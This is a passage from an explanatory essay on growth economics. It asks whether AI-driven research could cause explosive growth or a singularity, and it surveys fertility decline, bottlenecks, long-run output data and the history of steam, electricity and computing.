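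The length of a round also determines whether a singularity is possible. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if each round takes at least a week, a singularity is impossible however large the improvement per round, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Most growth models omit this limit because they treat improvement as continuous. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that, in a continuous model of software research, any fixed delay before better AI contributes to further research also prevents a singularity.

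Growth can still be very fast without one. A program that improved by 10% in each monthly round would be about three times as good after a year. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while machines shorten each round, settle at a fast steady rate when the rounds cannot get any shorter, and then slow as the technology approaches its limits. Growth in world output might pass 30% at some point on such a path, but only if better AI were useful in the rest of the economy.

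Small differences near the threshold have large effects on timing. Li and colleagues take their values for software, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues. With these values, their formula gives a singularity after about 17 months if software quality at first doubles every 4.5 months and there is no delay. But λ above 1 means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, which most growth models rule out. With λ at 1, the same β would put software just below the threshold, and no singularity would occur. Tadepalli's central estimate is just above the threshold and gives a singularity after about eight years.

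Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random, using the same values of λ and β. If each improvement adds 1% to software quality, the date is fairly predictable, with a 90% range of 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each one doubles quality, the range is 10 to 32 months. These figures illustrate the mathematics and leave out shortages of data and computing power.

An observer in this model may have little warning. When each improvement doubles quality, even someone who sees every improvement as it happens needs about 17 months on average to distinguish accelerating progress from steady progress with a 5% error rate. By then, there are usually one to three months left. Real observers have less information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that people who disagree about an intelligence explosion also make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data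 on automation may not settle the dispute before an explosion begins or fails to begin.

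## Models in which growth slows or stops

New ideas have to come from people until machines can do research, and the world's population may soon start to shrink. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, works out what standard growth models predict if the population keeps shrinking instead of stabilising. Income per person levels off at a ceiling, while the population slowly disappears. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

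### A finite supply of research

Suppose the population and the research workforce both shrink by 1% a year forever. If researchers do 1 unit of work this year, they do 0.99 units next year, about 0.98 the year after, and so on. The series adds up to 100 units, so all research from now on would take no more work than today's workforce could do in a century if it stayed the same size.

How much a century of research adds to income depends on β. Jones assumes that technology now improves by 1% a year and that income rises in step with it. If ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), the century multiplies income by about 2.7. If β is 3, it raises income by only 59%. For any β above zero, the ceiling is

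highest income / today's income = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

where g is the current growth rate and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. Jones also tries λ = 0.75 and β = 2, which fit the evidence on research productivity about as well, and the rise is then about 90%. Jones's model leaves out capital. If firms invested more as technology improved, as they do in Solow's model, the ceiling would be between 2 and 2.7 times today's income for these two sets of values.

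If the population stays constant, however small, technology has no such ceiling and never stops growing, though its growth becomes extremely slow. With β at 3 and growth starting at 1% a year, technology would double in about 230 years and double again in another 1,900.

A shrinking population also leaves more machines and buildings for each person. Jones finds that this can sustain growth only if the population falls faster than capital wears out, but populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year while capital loses at least 3%. Education can sustain growth only if each generation gains more from its years at school than the last. Moving more people into research would raise the ceiling, but only until everyone suitable was doing it.

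### Where birth rates stand

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population constant without migration. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that the world average has fallen from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2, and that two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is below 2.

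The United Nations put the world fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman in 2023 and expects 2.2 in 2030, according to the Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level*. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think it has probably fallen below replacement already. Most of the recent fall has been in low- and middle-income countries. Fernández-Villaverde's 2025 figures include 1.06 for Colombia and 1.44 for Iran, as quoted in Pielke (2025), *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*. World population will keep growing for some time because today's large young generations are still having children. *Terra Incognita* projects that it will peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects, according to Aris (2026), *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

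Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound as women have children they had postponed, but not much more. Their guesses for the long run are about 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, with only very religious societies holding at 1.8. If generations are 30 years apart, Jones's formulas turn such rates into the following ceilings:

| Children per woman | Yearly fall in population | Highest income if β = 3 | Highest income if β = 0 |
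|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 1.9 times today's | 7 times today's |
| 1.5 | 1.1% | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |

Incomes would approach these ceilings slowly. Jones estimates that getting halfway would take 85 to 133 years if the population fell by 0.5% a year.

### If births recover

Jones then lets families choose how many children to have. Parents weigh the time children take against their wish for descendants. They ignore the ideas their children might have, which would benefit everyone, so they have fewer children than would be best for their descendants as a whole. A society that corrected for this, for instance by subsidising parents, could reach what Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos. In his example, population then grows by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43%, both indefinitely.

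But a society can wait too long to raise fertility. As the population shrinks and knowledge accumulates, an extra child adds fewer new ideas relative to the existing stock. Eventually even a government that counted the value of those ideas would choose a shrinking population. In Jones's example, this happens once technology is improving by less than 0.1% a year. If technology is initially improving by 1% a year and the population falls by 0.5% a year, this takes about 240 years. That leaves plenty of time to act, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see nothing in the economy that would push fertility back to 2.1 children per woman by itself.

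AI could remove the ceiling without any more births. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, with an elasticity of 0.5 between research tasks, automating 1% of the remaining human tasks has the same effect as hiring 2% more researchers. Automating 0.5% of the remaining tasks each year would therefore offset a 1% annual fall in the number of researchers. To keep technology improving by 1% a year despite that fall, with β at 3, machines would have to take over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. If automation stopped while people still did some tasks, the ceiling would return at a higher level. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that even AI with no role in research could offset some of the drag from ageing populations and harder research by raising productivity elsewhere.

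### When automation reduces saving

Automation can also cause a decline. In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff divide life into two periods. The young are unskilled, live on wages, and invest part of those wages in capital and in their own skills. The old are skilled and own the capital. Smart machines replace young workers but make the skills of the old more valuable.

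Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 in wages to the young, who invest half, or 30. Better machines raise output to 120 but cut young people's wages to 40, so investment falls by a third, to 20. The old are richer, but they spend their gains because they have no later period to save for. The next generation therefore has less capital to work with, which lowers its wages further. The decline eventually stops, but later generations can end up poorer than people were before the machines improved.

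Growth can stop even under full automation if all saving comes from the wages of the young. In the equation Y = AK + BL, each worker earns B, however many machines there are, so the capital the young carry into the next period can never exceed BL. Output therefore stops growing, even if one machine can build several others in a year.

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs, 2015) models an economy in which technological progress makes computer code last longer. Longer-lasting code is worth more, so demand for programmers rises at first. Later, companies need less new code because they can keep using the old code. A company that uses 100 programs needs 100 new ones every year if each lasts a year, but only 10 if each lasts ten years. Programmers' wages then fall, so they save less, the capital stock shrinks, and output can end up lower than it was at the start.

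The decline in these models requires that most saving comes from wages and that machines lower those wages. The first condition is doubtful, because people who live on capital currently save more than people who live on wages. Owners of capital also leave money to their children, and companies reinvest profits. In these models, more capable AI would not reverse the decline and could deepen it, but redistribution could reverse it. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that the right transfers from old to young can leave every generation better off.

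### When copying is too easy

Aghion and colleagues consider another way AI could slow growth. If AI makes it easy to copy a rival's invention, companies have less reason to invent. Some threat of imitation is useful, because a company may innovate to stay ahead of its competitors. But if copying becomes too easy, competitors take the profits before the inventor has recovered the cost of the invention.

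Suppose an invention earns $10 million a year until someone copies it, and the interest rate is 5%. The invention is worth $200 million if nobody ever copies it, $40 million if copying takes five years on average, and about $5 million if it takes six months. A company would not spend $50 million on research in either of the last two cases. But AI might also cut the cost of the research to $5 million, which would clearly be worth spending if copying took five years. Innovation falls only if AI makes copying easier by more than it makes inventing cheaper. Even then, if research effort settles at a lower share of the economy instead of disappearing, output in the semi-endogenous model is lower but its long-run growth rate is unchanged.

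### Nine objections to explosive growth

Other limits could keep growth far below 30% without reducing it below its present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections to the claim that AI able to replace human workers would cause explosive growth. The probabilities below come from their verbal scale.

| Objection | What would have to be true | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
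| Regulation | Restrictions hold across most of the world for decades | 10–33% |
| Scarce inputs | Land, energy or slow construction limits output early | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | Machines take many decades to take over all tasks | 10–33% |
| Unreliable AI | People must supervise it or keep making key decisions | 10–33% |
| Poor measurement | Official statistics miss most of the growth | 10–33% |
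| Harder research | Research is harder than estimated, and digital workers are expensive | 1–10% |
| Taste for human work | Buyers insist on people for a large share of services | 1–10% |
| Past technologies | AI affects growth no more than electricity did | 1–10% |
| Laws of physics | The economy is already close to physical limits | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu do not think any single objection is decisive. They find slow automation a more compelling objection than most, and they also take regulation and scarce inputs seriously. Poor measurement would hide fast growth but would not slow it.

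Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work. If the nine objections were independent, the midpoints of the ranges would leave only a 24% chance that none of them held. Their estimate is higher because they expect the objections to be correlated. If large numbers of AI systems are very good at solving problems, they could find ways around many bottlenecks at once.

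### Land, energy and construction

Earth receives roughly 10,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and towns and roads cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could rise at least a hundredfold with no gain in efficiency, enough for about 17 years of growth at 30% a year. This is a generous estimate of the room for growth, because farms and forests also need land and costs would rise long before cities covered all of it. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond!*, criticises prominent work on innovation and growth for ignoring energy.

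The share of income that goes to the owners of fixed resources, such as land, is a better guide to whether growth will keep accelerating. On the estimate of research difficulty that Erdil and Besiroglu use, the feedback between output and research stops accelerating growth if that share exceeds about 32%, far above the 5% that Trammell and Korinek assumed for land. But the share would rise if land were hard to replace and AI made everything else cheap. AI could delay that rise by using land and energy more efficiently, but the supply of land would still be fixed.

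Construction might also be too slow for explosive growth, which would require twice the pace of China's best years. China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and around 15% at its fastest, while the country was copying equipment that others had already designed.

### Clancy's bottlenecks

Clancy and Besiroglu (2023) debated the same question in *The Great Inflection*. They defined explosive growth as growth per person of at least ten times the past century's average, or about 20% a year, sustained for a decade or more. Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65% if AI can do nearly all human work. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, put it at 10% to 20%, though he expected AI to raise growth somewhat.

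Clancy argued that the economy has been automating work for a century without growing faster. Cranes replaced dockworkers and computers replaced people who did sums by hand, and the workers moved to other jobs. If each year machines take over 1% of research tasks and research gets 1% harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Explosive growth would require much faster automation, or machines that can do everything.

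The outcome depends heavily on how quickly the last tasks are automated. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines are plentiful, automating 1% of the original tasks every year raises growth from 2% to 30% by the time about 8% of the tasks are left. Automating 1% of the *remaining* tasks every year, as in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, keeps growth at 2%. Besiroglu expected the faster pattern because earlier machines each did one narrow job and required new factory layouts, while AI could take over many jobs at once. Clancy replied that the computing power used to train AI had grown 100-million-fold in a decade with no visible effect on growth. That is weak evidence because AI still did very little of the economy's work.

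Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation down. Many of these are existing rules, such as clinical trials for new drugs, planning permission for buildings, and licences for lawyers and plumbers. Erdil and Besiroglu concentrate on restrictions aimed at AI, which they think would be only partly effective, as nuclear arms control has been. They also cite Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s onwards and Britain had repealed by the 1840s. Ordinary regulation may be a bigger obstacle than rules written for AI, because a company cannot openly sell an unapproved drug, whereas a smuggled machine works as well as a legal one. Governments would also have to change ordinary regulation sector by sector.

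Physical experiments take time as well. Crops have to grow, and a trial of a drug for a slow disease has to wait for the disease to progress. If each of ten experiments takes three years and depends on the one before, the series takes 30 years however many researchers there are. Besiroglu replied that a much larger research effort could run many experiments at the same time, design them better and replace some with simulations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress in a decade, with λ fixed at 0.75. It also acknowledges that additional AI researchers may eventually have almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments. λ in the idea production function would then fall towards zero. AI could still speed up fields such as mathematics, where researchers rarely have to wait for physical processes.

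People may also want some services to come from other people, just as they still pay to watch human chess players. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people reserved 10% of tasks for humans and the elasticity were 0.7, output could still rise about 3,000-fold. If they reserved 25% and the elasticity were one third, output could rise only eightfold, which would not be explosive growth if it took more than about eight years. Both figures assume unlimited output of everything else.

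Spending would shift towards services provided by humans as other things became cheap. GDP growth is roughly the average of growth rates across sectors, weighted by each sector's share of spending. If 90% of spending went on services whose output could not grow, doubling the output of everything else in a year would add only about 10% to GDP. Better AI cannot raise this limit unless people's tastes change.

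Clancy did not think any one bottleneck would be enough to hold back growth. Materials might limit one industry, regulation another and missing data a third, while prices fell in the unaffected industries and they shrank as a share of the economy. Clancy and Besiroglu differ most on this point. If the obstacles have little in common, AI must overcome them one at a time, and even a very capable system could take decades. Clancy also doubted that growth models could be trusted so far outside the conditions they were built to explain. Besiroglu answered that growth has accelerated this much before, after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution.

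## Evidence from very long-run output data

Besiroglu answers Clancy with historical evidence. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years, so the growth rate has risen greatly. Several researchers have fitted equations to the whole record to see whether the rise follows a pattern that might continue. In some of these equations, population or output becomes infinite this century.

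One such date, Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that world population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) reports that they used 24 estimates of past population and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population. This is the equation dx/dt = x² from the first section. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. The population scientist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

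On such a curve, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. It should have doubled between 1960 and 1993, and again by 2010. Willms notes that population was above the curve in 1994. The second doubling has still not happened.

### How the series are built

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so researchers estimate it by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at output per person. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) puts world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 prices, which is 4 million people times $400, a standard figure for bare subsistence. By AD 1 output is $78 billion, 49 times as much. Population rises 42-fold over these ten thousand years and income per person only 17%, so the growth in the output series almost entirely reflects estimated population growth.

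Most of the population figures come from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. For dates after 200 BC they could use sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, but for earlier dates they had only archaeology and anthropology. Roodman quotes them in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) as saying that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often". One published set of error ranges is ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC. Other authors' totals are mostly similar, but those authors often copied or adjusted earlier figures. De Long warns in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) that agreement does not make the estimates correct.

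The income figures are even less certain. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world growth, by De Long and by the economic historian Angus Maddison. De Long noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. He used this relationship to infer incomes as far back as one million BC. He also multiplied growth since 1800 by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for new kinds of goods. Output rises 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with that adjustment and 59-fold without it.

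Roodman instead takes Maddison's incomes for AD 1, 1000 and 1500 and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, when historians think the surviving Europeans became richer.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) offered an economic explanation for the acceleration. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something. Since ideas are non-rival, technology then improves twice as fast in a population twice as large.

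He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that better technology led to more people instead of richer people. When farmers can grow more food, more children survive, until income per person is back at subsistence. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people. The two assumptions together give

growth rate of population = constant × population

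Kremer tested this on 37 population estimates going back to one million BC. In his simplest fit, each additional billion people adds 0.52 percentage points to annual growth:

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth predicted by the fit | Estimated growth to the next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
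| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The fit is impressive for a one-line model, though population stagnated or fell during the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the wars of the early seventeenth century. Recent figures also dominate this version of the test because they are much larger than the others. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, population still predicted growth, but less closely.

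His other test hardly depends on the ancient population figures. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas at the end of the ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors. By 1500, their technology ranked in order of their size. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. The Tasmanians had neither, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out.

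If size made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. That is decent evidence that population matters for invention, but there are only four cases, and the regions differed in more than size. More than half of Australia is desert, for instance. The comparison is also little help in estimating how strong the effect is. When Kremer set the constant to match the Old World, the model predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, about a sixth of the estimated number.

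### Three modes of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history without continuous acceleration. In this paper, which he revised in 2000, growth is steady for long periods and then changes to a much faster steady rate. Hanson started from De Long's output series, replaced the oldest population figures and extended the series to two million BC. His preferred equation has three modes:

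| Mode | Doubling time | Equivalent annual growth | Date it became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | Two million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 |

The average error is 1.7%, against 10% for the best curve that runs to infinity. But the 11.6% annual growth in the last row of the table looks wrong, because the world economy has never grown that fast. Hanson argues that farming and industry complement each other, so the transition between them is slow and growth was still rising when he wrote. Since then, world growth has been about 3% a year, with no sign of such a rise. In another version, with four modes, output in the latest mode doubles every 15 years, which is closer to actual growth.

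Hanson then estimates how fast another growth mode might be. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, far faster than the 18 months in his model of machine workers. At 2.3 weeks per doubling, output would rise 10,000-fold in about seven months. Without gains in efficiency, the economy would then need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Hanson expects a mode this fast to run into physical limits within decades at most.

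The date of the next growth mode is even less certain than its speed. If each mode lasts until output has grown as much as it did in earlier modes, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives dates between 2067 and 2120. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

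Long-run output data seem to support Hanson's model of successive growth modes only weakly. Hanson checked his equations by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would rise 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold. But this tests only growth within modes that had already begun. There are only two examples of a jump to a new mode, or three if, like Hanson, one counts the much earlier growth of animal brains. The equations also don't include a cause for a new mode. Roodman objects that, taken literally, they imply that the beginnings of industry already existed two million years ago and were merely too small to notice.

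### Adding chance to the curve

Roodman's paper, which he posted again in May 2026, returns to continuous acceleration but allows for accidents of history. Its equation is roughly

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is world output, s measures how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ, which is usually negative, represents wear and loss. The exponent B matters most because it determines whether growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. If B is zero, growth is steady on average. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and the smooth version of the equation reaches a singularity. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time.

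The shocks have lasting effects because an economy shrunk by a plague also grows more slowly afterwards. Roodman simulated twenty histories starting in 10,000 BC. One reached infinite output by 3000 BC, while others had not reached it by AD 5000. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his simulations. In simulations that start from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

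Roodman estimated the probability that output never explodes at 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that chance would make infinite output avoidable. The estimate depends on the equation being correct and staying correct. It therefore shows only that shocks as large as those in the record would almost certainly not stop an economy that obeyed the equation.

The date changes surprisingly little when the data are changed. Lowering all the estimates by their margins of error, which are largest for the oldest ones, moves it to 2050, and raising them moves it to 2043. If the series begins at one million BC, the date is 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the series includes recent output once a decade or once a year.

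The equation is less accurate at predicting later output than at fitting past data. For each date, Roodman fitted it to the earlier data and compared its forecast with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while the four most recent values, from 1990 onwards, were all low. A correct model's errors would be random, so three high values in a row suggest that the Industrial Revolution broke with the earlier pattern.

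The world economy has since fallen far behind the model's projection. Without shocks or wear, the projected growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left. With 28 years left in 2019, the world economy should have grown by about 6.5% that year, roughly double the actual rate. By 2026 output should have been two-thirds larger than in 2019, whereas growth of 3% a year would have made it less than a quarter larger.

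The equation also fits total output much better than output per person. When Roodman fitted it to income per person in France, which he used to represent the countries with the most advanced technology, the median simulated path became infinite by 6600 BC. The curve therefore describes growth that came mostly from rising population, and is much less informative about growth in income per person in the most technologically advanced countries.

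### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data cannot support any of these curves. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a single large change in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as thousands of years of acceleration.

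Whether population growth appears to accelerate before industrialization can depend on one guess, the population in AD 1. Kremer puts it at 170 million, which implies that population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. But he also lists another demographer's estimates, which have a midpoint of 300 million. With that figure, the two rates are 0.043% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears. Roodman's checks would not reveal this problem, because he raised or lowered all the estimates together.

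Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Roodman's only to population data from before 1700. The exponent was between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, so the data are compatible with steady growth. He looked at archaeological evidence too, in particular counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which some researchers use to track population. These counts show bursts of growth in different regions at different times, often after intensive farming began there. He gives about a one in three chance that such data are useless for this question.

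He also doubts the theory, because foragers, farmers and industrial societies seem to him to have grown for different reasons. Human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers, whereas farmers cleared land and spread better crops, and modern economies have organised research. In Kremer's theory, most of the acceleration comes from growing population. If ideas get even slightly harder to find, the theory implies that a hunter-gatherer population as large as today's world population would innovate faster than modern societies do. Roodman answers that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that larger populations could improve those faster as well.

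Roodman's main reply is that Garfinkel largely tested the wrong value of B. Much of Garfinkel's essay argues against a B of 1, the value in the simplest form of Kremer's theory. But growth accelerates for any B above zero, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero is the more important question. A B above zero is easier to support than a B of 1, but Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 still includes zero. The case for a positive B therefore depends heavily on the growth that came with industrialization, which a single jump would also explain.

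The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve on different grounds in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. He argued that a model with several jumps has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. He also pointed out that growth has risen gradually since 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel replied that a transition to industry could itself take a few centuries, and that even the figures for 1500 to 1800 are rough. I see no way to settle this with the present data.

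### The break after 1960

Neither description fits the past sixty years well. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Roodman. Output growth also slowed, from an average of about 5% a year in the 1960s to 3% in the 1980s in De Long's series without the adjustment for new goods. Output roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, so with an exponent of 0.55, growth should have risen to nearly 8%.

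Kremer explains the break by changes in birth and death rates. When people are very poor, extra income keeps more children alive. At higher incomes, parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on each child's education, so they have fewer children. In the full version of his model, technology eventually improves too quickly for population to keep up. Income per person then rises and population growth falls, which removes one of the causes of the earlier acceleration.

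Kremer wrote three decades after the break, so he did not predict it. But births per woman have more than halved since 1950, so falling fertility is a better explanation for the break than bad luck. The size of that fall does not show how much of the slowdown in output growth it caused. Poor countries catching up with rich ones also added to world growth in these decades, and this catch-up growth will eventually end.

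In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) argues that slower population growth broke the loop between output and the number of inventors, and that machine researchers might restore it. The historical data can support the claim that this loop once existed, but they include no period in which machines replaced people in it.

Roodman leaves open whether the slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so. He reads the infinity in his equation as a sign of instability, which could lead to collapse as well as to faster growth. In one of his simulations, the growing economy uses up natural resources, and output rises sharply before falling to almost nothing.

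### How soon another jump might come

On Roodman's figures, world output now grows nearly 80 times as fast as it did between 10,000 BC and AD 1. Even if the ancient estimates are wrong by a factor of two, the change is enormous. The stability of the past century or two is therefore not enough reason to forecast that growth will stay near its present rate. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that a new, faster mode of growth is possible even if growth has changed in jumps. Garfinkel thinks that if the growth rate has already jumped twice, with farming and with industry, a simple extrapolation gives a better than even chance of at least one more jump.

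That estimate has no date, and the date depends on how one measures time. Measured in years, two jumps in 12,000 years would make the chance of another in the next century less than 2%. Christiano would measure time in doublings of output, because a larger and faster-growing economy changes more in a year. Output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BC, or seven or eight times per jump. At 3% growth, it would double about four times in the next century, which would make the chance of a jump about 40%. Two past jumps are not enough to establish which measure is right. Choosing between them requires a theory of what caused the jumps and evidence that something similar could happen now.

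## Evidence from past technologies since the steam engine

Economists can measure the effects of steam, electricity and computing far better than those of early farming. All three are general-purpose technologies, but none could do everything a worker does. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2001) estimated how much each added to growth in the leading economy of its day.

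A new technology adds to growth as firms install more of the equipment and as the equipment becomes cheaper or better. Both effects are proportional to the technology's share of the economy. Between 1800 and 1830, Britain's stock of steam power grew by about 5% a year but earned only 0.2% of national income, so it added about 0.01 percentage points to annual growth.

| Technology | Period | Points added to annual growth | Growth of output per person |
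|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| | 1800–30 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 1.1% |
| Electricity (US) | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 2.0% |
| | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 2.1% |
| Computing (US) | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 2.3% |
| | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 1.4% |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 3.3% |

The last column follows from the share of growth Crafts attributes to each technology. The electricity figures include gains from reorganising factories, but the others leave out such gains, which are hard to measure.

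### Steam

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but water power remained cheaper for most users for decades, and steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830. A horsepower of steam in a Lancashire cotton mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Better boilers let engineers use steam at much higher pressure, and the cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) finds that steam added most to growth between 1850 and 1870, some 80 years after Watt's engine. Even then it added only 0.38 percentage points a year, about two-thirds of it from railways.

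British growth had already risen by then. Total output grew by 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7% from 1780 to 1831 and 2.4% from 1831 to 1873. More workers and more capital account for most of the first increase, and steam for almost none of it. The famous textile machines of the eighteenth century first ran on other power sources. Crafts cites an estimate that British income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

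Growth therefore accelerated during the Industrial Revolution through many changes at once rather than through a single technology. This weakens a common argument against explosive growth, that no invention has ever visibly raised the growth rate.

### Electricity

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Machines had to stand where a shaft could reach them, and the shafts kept turning even when most machines were idle. According to Devine (1983), turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

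Many factories first used electric motors to turn shorter shafts, each driving a group of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

Manufacturers gained much more once they put a motor on every machine. They could arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings. Some reported 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, but national figures later showed much faster productivity growth too. Crafts puts total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing at 0.5% a year from 1899 to 1919 and 5.3% from 1919 to 1929, and attributes 2.4 percentage points of the later figure to motors on individual machines.

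Edison's first generating station opened in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass 50% until the 1920s, about 40 years after the station opened. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 paper and returned to it in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). David argues that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth after it is more than halfway adopted, even though it may spread fastest at the beginning.

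The surge is hard to see in the economy as a whole. Output per person grew by 2.1% a year in the 1920s, almost the same rate as over the full three decades, although electricity contributed much more in that decade. Manufacturing was only about 30% of the economy, and growth elsewhere was slower.

### Computing and the Solow paradox

American output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972 and 1.3% a year from 1972 to 1988, according to David. Companies were buying computers rapidly during the second period. In 1987 Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this combination of rapid computer adoption and slow productivity growth the Solow paradox.

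Crafts thinks the paradox came mostly from unrealistic expectations. Computers, software and communications equipment accounted for only about 3% of income between 1974 and 1990, yet they added more to annual growth than steam ever had. David attributes the paradox to companies not having reorganised their work yet. Many gave employees personal computers but kept the old mainframes and used the new machines largely as terminals. Early factories had similarly connected electric motors to the old shafts.

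Productivity growth then picked up, from 1.5% a year in 1991–95 to 2.4% in 1996–2001. Based on the figures in Crafts's later paper, computing's contribution rose by 0.9 percentage points between these periods, enough to account for the whole increase. David had hoped for such a surge, though he had warned against using the history of electricity to predict its timing or size.

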